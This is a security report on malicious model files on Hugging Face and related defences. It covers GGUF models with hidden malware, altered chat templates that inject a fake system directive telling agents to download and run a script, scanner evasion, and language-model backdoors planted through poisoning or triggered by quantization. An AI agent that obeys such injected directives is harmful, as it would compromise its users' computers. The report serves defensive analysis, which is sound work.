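### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 the security project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün, who wrote its report, describes five malicious models in GGUF, the usual file format for language models that people run on their own computers. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) lists the downloads for each account:

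| Account | Models | Downloads | What the attacker added | What sets off the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A hidden Windows program and an altered chat template | The user runs a command that the model prints |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An altered chat template | An AI agent follows an instruction that the user can't see |

A GGUF file begins with a header, a table of metadata and a list of tensors, followed by the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the list points to, so they ignore anything after the last tensor. Mir2k put an 11.47-megabyte program there. In one of the two files, half a megabyte of filler follows the program, so a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes finds nothing. In the other, compression hides the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for.

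A tool that parses the format can find such data with simple arithmetic. Suppose the weights start at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later. The file should be 5,006,000,000 bytes long, apart from a little padding. If it is 5,017,470,000 bytes long, 11.47 megabytes are unaccounted for. The safetensors library does this check itself and rejects any file whose tensors don't fill it exactly.

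The hidden program can't start on its own, so Mir2k also altered the chat template, which in a GGUF file is a small program in the metadata. llama.cpp runs the template in a restricted engine without access to the operating system, but the attackers only needed it to add text to the conversation. Mir2k's template adds a system message that makes the model begin every answer with a PowerShell command. If the user pastes the command into PowerShell, it extracts the hidden program from the model file and runs it. The program, ollie, gives the attacker remote control of the computer, steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle.

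When a user's message contains the words "What is", the timdedid templates insert a fake system directive instructing an agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. malspark could not recover the attack's next stage.

Düzgün's headline figure of more than 2,400 victims is too high, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and downloading or loading the files did no harm by itself. The user also had to paste a strange command or give an agent permission to run commands. The number of malicious models is probably too low as a count for the whole hub, because malspark scanned for altered templates and hidden data, which would miss harmful Python code and harmful weights.

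### A trigger that arrived in an update

Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates but with the program already inside. The account then changed both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The first change made the command look for the model in one fixed folder, and the second made it search the user's whole profile.

Users who followed the main branch received the trigger with their next download. Pinning the earlier version stopped the attack for early users because its template lacked the trigger, but the hidden program stayed on their disks. Someone who first chose the model on 27 November would have pinned the version with the trigger, and every hash would have matched.

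The update would also have been hard to review. In a safetensors repository, the chat template is usually a separate text file, so Git shows which lines changed. But a GGUF file holds the template and the weights together, so Git shows only a new hash for several gigabytes of data. A reviewer needs a tool that extracts the template from both versions and compares them.

Accounts differ on when Hugging Face removed the models. Düzgün found all five still online on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, and gave a final count of 2,807 downloads. The Hong Kong journalist 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, gives the same count but dates the removal to 29 November. Given Faisal's report, Hugging Face most likely removed the models on 27 or 28 November. Time zones could explain the later date,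 because late evening on the 28th in Pakistan, where Faisal's outlet is based, is already the 29th in Hong Kong.

黃 also describes the first uploads as completely clean, but according to malspark's evidence, only their templates were clean. Hugging Face's removal did not end the danger, because a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another public source of models, when Faisal checked.

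### Reading the chat template

Chat templates are short, and anyone who can read simple code can see when one inserts extra instructions. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* attributes the problem to habit, since few people treat templates as code that needs a security review. The company counted over 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF, and found distinct chat templates in only around 2,600. An organisation could therefore keep a list of hashes of the templates its reviewers have approved, and read only new templates.

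It can also ignore the template in the file. llama.cpp accepts a reviewed template through the option `--chat-template-file`, which would have removed the trigger from all five malicious models. The hidden program would have stayed in Mir2k's files, but malspark's free tool gguf-radar can rebuild a GGUF file with the same weights and without the extra data. The rebuilt file has a new hash, so the reviewers have to record it in their manifest.

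### How static scanners miss pickle malware

A *static scanner* examines a file without running it. For a pickle file, it reads the instructions and checks the name of every function the file would import against a list. Some scanners use a list of dangerous functions. Others, such as Trail of Bits' Fickling, use a list of trusted machine-learning libraries and report anything else.

A scanner that checks for a list of dangerous functions misses any that aren't on the list. It can also read a file differently from the software that loads it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that the security company ReversingLabs found in early 2025. Their pickle files were deliberately broken partway through, and Python ran the attacker's code before reaching the broken part. Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face used, reported an error there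 but not the dangerous functions before it. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved Picklescan's handling of broken files.

A year later, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reported another malicious file that scanners had failed to flag. A repository labeled as a Qwen2 language model contained only a pickle file that opened a connection to the attacker's server. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and each of the hub's scanners had either found no issue or not finished. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, while even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so checking its size would have been enough to raise suspicion. This is a single report by an independent researcher.

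False alarms are the other problem with scanning. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. Other researchers monitored the hub for three months and identified 91 malicious models. The two counts differ in period and method, but the gap is so wide that most of the flagged models were probably not attacks. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless models would produce about 33,000 false alarms across 3.27 million repositories, and few people would investigate them all.

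### Restricted loading

A *restricted loader* checks the file against its list of allowed functions while loading it, and stops at the first function not on the list. The trick with the broken pickle file fails because the loader blocks the dangerous function before anything can call it. PyTorch's weights-only reader and PickleBall work this way, and Fickling can also enforce its rules during loading.

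The protection also stops some harmless models from loading, about one in five in PickleBall's test, and users may then switch it off, as Flair's maintainers did. A scanner with the same error rate would only print a warning, which would disrupt users less but be easier to ignore.

PickleBall and Fickling also cover only pickle files, and mostly only what happens during loading. A TensorFlow model can include file and network operations that run later, when somebody uses the model.

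### Testing the claims of "safe" settings and labels

Some frameworks and hubs advertise their own protections. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, reviewed five popular frameworks and five hubs, then attacked the ones that promised safety without restricting what a model could contain. The frameworks and add-ons they attacked were Keras, with its `safe_mode` setting, and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Both avoid pickle and describe a model in JSON.

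The researchers read the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model run arbitrary code while it loaded. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded their demonstration models to Hugging Face, with its permission, to see whether its scanners would catch them.

| Library | How the attack worked | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The configuration named an ordinary Python function as a layer of the model | Unsafe |
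| Keras | The model used Keras's own functions to turn off safe mode | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras | The model came in an older format, for which Keras ignored `safe_mode` without a warning | Unsafe |
| Skops | The library checked the type of an object but not which part of it the model then used | Safe |
| Skops | The library checked a function's full name but used only part of it | Safe |
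| Skops | The library switched to a pickle-based loader without a warning | Unsafe |

The most worrying result is that Hugging Face labelled two working attacks "Safe". None of the scanners supported the Skops format, but instead of reporting the format as unsupported, Protect AI's scanner showed "No issue" and JFrog's showed "not a model". Hugging Face combined these results into the "Safe" label. The gap is harder to excuse because Skops was Hugging Face's own project.

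Whether Picklescan examined a file depended on the file's extension. It flagged the researchers' malicious pickle file under some extensions but reported the same file as "not a pickle" under others.

For comparison, the researchers also uploaded harmless models. Two contained a Lambda layer, which lets a Keras model include custom code. The code did nothing, but Hugging Face labelled both models unsafe. Its final label is the most severe result from any scanner, so a false alarm from one scanner can get a harmless model labelled unsafe. The same rule lets one scanner make up for another's miss, as in one test where JFrog's scanner detected a malicious Lambda layer that Protect AI's missed.

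The security of loading a model from JSON depends on what the library does with the description in the file. If the description can name any Python function and the library calls it, the file is effectively a program. The Keras developers responded to the first flaw by restricting imports to trusted modules, mostly Keras itself. The second attack used functions inside those modules. ONNX, another model format, avoids much of this risk by allowing only a fixed set of mathematical operations, but many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it.

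Google's security team at first declined to fix the flaw with the older format, and told the researchers that it no longer regarded `safe_mode` as a security boundary. It added that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway. Users need at least Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 for all six fixes.

A small survey suggests that the names of such settings affect how safe users feel. Digregorio and colleagues showed four short scripts to 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models, and asked how comfortable they would be running each. Changing `safe_mode` from `False` to `True` raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, whose name doesn't mention safety, raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0, although it restricts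 the file more tightly. Most respondents (39) also said they would feel more comfortable with a hub that has scanners. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the figures may not hold for users in general.

### Watching a model load and run

*Dynamic analysis* runs the model in a controlled environment and records what it does to the machine. A program has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network, and each such request is a *system call*. An attacker can disguise the instructions in a model file in many ways, but code that starts a shell or contacts a server still has to make the corresponding system calls.

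In an earlier large study of Hugging Face models, Casey and colleagues watched for a fixed list of suspicious calls, such as those that open a connection or start a program. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) instead described what a model normally does and treated anything else as suspicious. They reason that models in the same framework behave much alike, because loading one means reading its files and building it in memory, whatever the model is for. Ordinary software varies far more, so this kind of monitoring has a reputation for false alarms there.

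Their design is called MOAT, and the program that implements it is RE-MOAT. It works as follows:

1. RE-MOAT takes the model through the phases of its life: loading, inference (producing answers) and training.
2. In each phase, a tracer records the system calls.
3. RE-MOAT translates the calls into broader actions, such as reading a file or starting a process.
4. It compares the actions with those that it expects in that phase of that framework, and reports any others.

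For example, a model would pass if it read its weights during loading but fail if it started a command shell, whether the instruction to do so was in a pickle file, a Keras configuration or a format that no scanner supports.

Digregorio and colleagues tested RE-MOAT on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from the collection used to test PickleBall. They found no missed attacks or false alarms. Four of the attacks used a flaw that was not yet public, so RE-MOAT could not have relied on a published detection signature for them.

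These results are very good, but the evidence on false alarms is stronger than the evidence on detection. The false-alarm tests used a large and varied sample. By a standard statistical rule, no false alarms in 77,974 trials means that the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 77,974, or about 0.004%. At that rate, scanning all 3.27 million repositories that malspark scanned would produce up to about 126 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. The evidence on detection comes from far fewer cases. Of the 31 demonstration attacks, 23 exploit the same eight published vulnerabilities. The researchers chose which attacks to include, and nobody designed those attacks to evade RE-MOAT in particular.

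An attacker who expected such a test could write the harmful code to act only after a certain date, only on a machine with valuable credentials, or only when it finds no sign of monitoring. According to Faisal, the ollie program in Mir2k's models already looks for virtual machines and analysis tools before it continues. Keeping the monitoring on in production could catch the code when it eventually acts, although recording system calls usually slows a program down.

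RE-MOAT would probably not have flagged Mir2k's models. They loaded and produced answers normally, because the harmful command was only text on the screen. The attack reached the operating system only when the user pasted that text into another program. RE-MOAT also excludes attacks on a model's answers, since it is designed to protect the machine.

### Backdoors in the weights

A *backdoor* in a model's weights makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as the yellow square on the stop sign. A scanner finds no suspicious function in the weights, and a tracer records the same system calls whether or not the trigger is present.

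In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that they had planted backdoors in language models by adding documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish to the training text. They trained models of several sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

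If the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, one person could write enough web pages to poison a large model. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The backdoor in this experiment only made the models produce nonsense, and more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code for certain users, may take more documents. The result also may not hold for models far above 13 billion parameters.

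#### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Testing a model before use can also mislead people if they run a different version from the one they tested. *Mind the Gap* presents an attack in which a model looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized to GGUF.

The attack works because rounding loses information. Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can choose either value in the full-precision model without affecting the quantized one. A single weight gives the attacker little freedom, but a model has billions. The attacker can train a harmful model, then adjust its full-precision weights until it behaves well. If each weight still rounds to the same value as before, quantizing the model makes it harmful again.

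GGUF's quantization methods are more complicated than the one in this example, and earlier attacks did not work on them. The attack in *Mind the Gap* overcomes this by using the measured difference between the original and quantized weights to decide how far each weight may move. It worked on three popular language models with nine types of GGUF quantization.

This complicates the advice that an organisation should quantize a signed original itself. Doing so still rules out a change by whoever published the quantized copy, but if the original's producer planned the attack, an honest engineer would unknowingly create the harmful version. Reviewers therefore need to test the exact quantized files that will go into production, and test again if they choose a different type of quantization.

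#### Searching for an unknown trigger

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a trigger by chance. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years, and the tester would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared.

Detection methods therefore look for traces the poisoning left in the model. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, because models with a backdoor tend to memorize some of the poisoned examples. The scanner then tries the fragments as triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's output and internal calculations.

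This method doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance, but it does require the weights, so it can't be used on a model that is available only through a provider's website. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output. A scanner has less to recognise when a backdoor makes a model slightly more favourable to one company, in different words each time. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor but can't rule one out, and it is even weaker evidence if the model's producer knew the method and trained the model to evade it.

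### Harmless parts that are harmful together

Reviewers who check each file separately can miss an attack spread over several. In Mir2k's models, the hidden program never starts without the template, and the template contains no malware. Similarly, in CVE-2026-4372, the configuration file only named a second repository, which contained the hostile code.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies a more deliberate version. The attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters the wrapper, which is the code that builds prompts and formats answers, and a metadata file that holds the wrapper's settings. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and stores two hashes in the metadata: a *keyed hash* of the marker, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the wrapper itself.

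When the wrapper runs, it computes both values again. If both match, it alters the model's answer, for example by adding text at the beginning. If either differs, the user sees the normal answer. Someone who edits the wrapper's code while investigating it will therefore switch the attack off, unless they change only spacing or comments. The researchers tried the mechanism with fifteen language and vision-language models, and it worked without any change to the weights.

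The paper only partly supports the idea that harmless components can become harmful together. The metadata is just two values that look random, but the wrapper already contains the branch that alters the answer, and a careful reader could find and question it. The attack also needs the secret key when it runs, and neither file contains it. Arif and colleagues assume that the key arrives separately, through an environment variable or a similar setting on the machine that runs the wrapper. A victim who only downloaded the two files would not have the key, so the attack would not activate. An attacker who can set variables on the victim's machine already has some access to it, and one who runs the service for the victim could alter the answers more simply.

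The experiment is more convincing as a warning about what organisations choose to check. If a manifest covers the weights but not the wrapper and its settings, an intruder could add this mechanism later and the integrity check would still pass.

### What training records could add

A signed record of how a producer trained a model could help users trace harm that is already in the weights. If the record identified every dataset by its hash and someone later found poisoned documents in one, users could look up which models were trained on it. Without such records, they would have to ask each producer or try to detect a backdoor in each model.

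Such a record depends on the honesty of whoever signs it. A producer who planted a backdoor can leave the poisoned dataset off the list, and users can't tell from the weights that something is missing. Even someone who could afford to repeat the training might not be able to confirm the record, because small differences in hardware or in the order of calculations can change the resulting weights and therefore their hashes.

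Training inside a secure enclave could reduce the need to trust the model's producer. The hardware could sign a statement that a specific program had read specific data and produced the weights, so the producer could no longer hide a dataset it had used. Users would still have to trust the hardware maker, and somebody would have to judge whether the data was clean.

That judgement is difficult even for an honest producer with complete records. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment made up about one part in 625,000 of the largest model's training text. If the other documents were of similar length, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of coming across a poisoned one.
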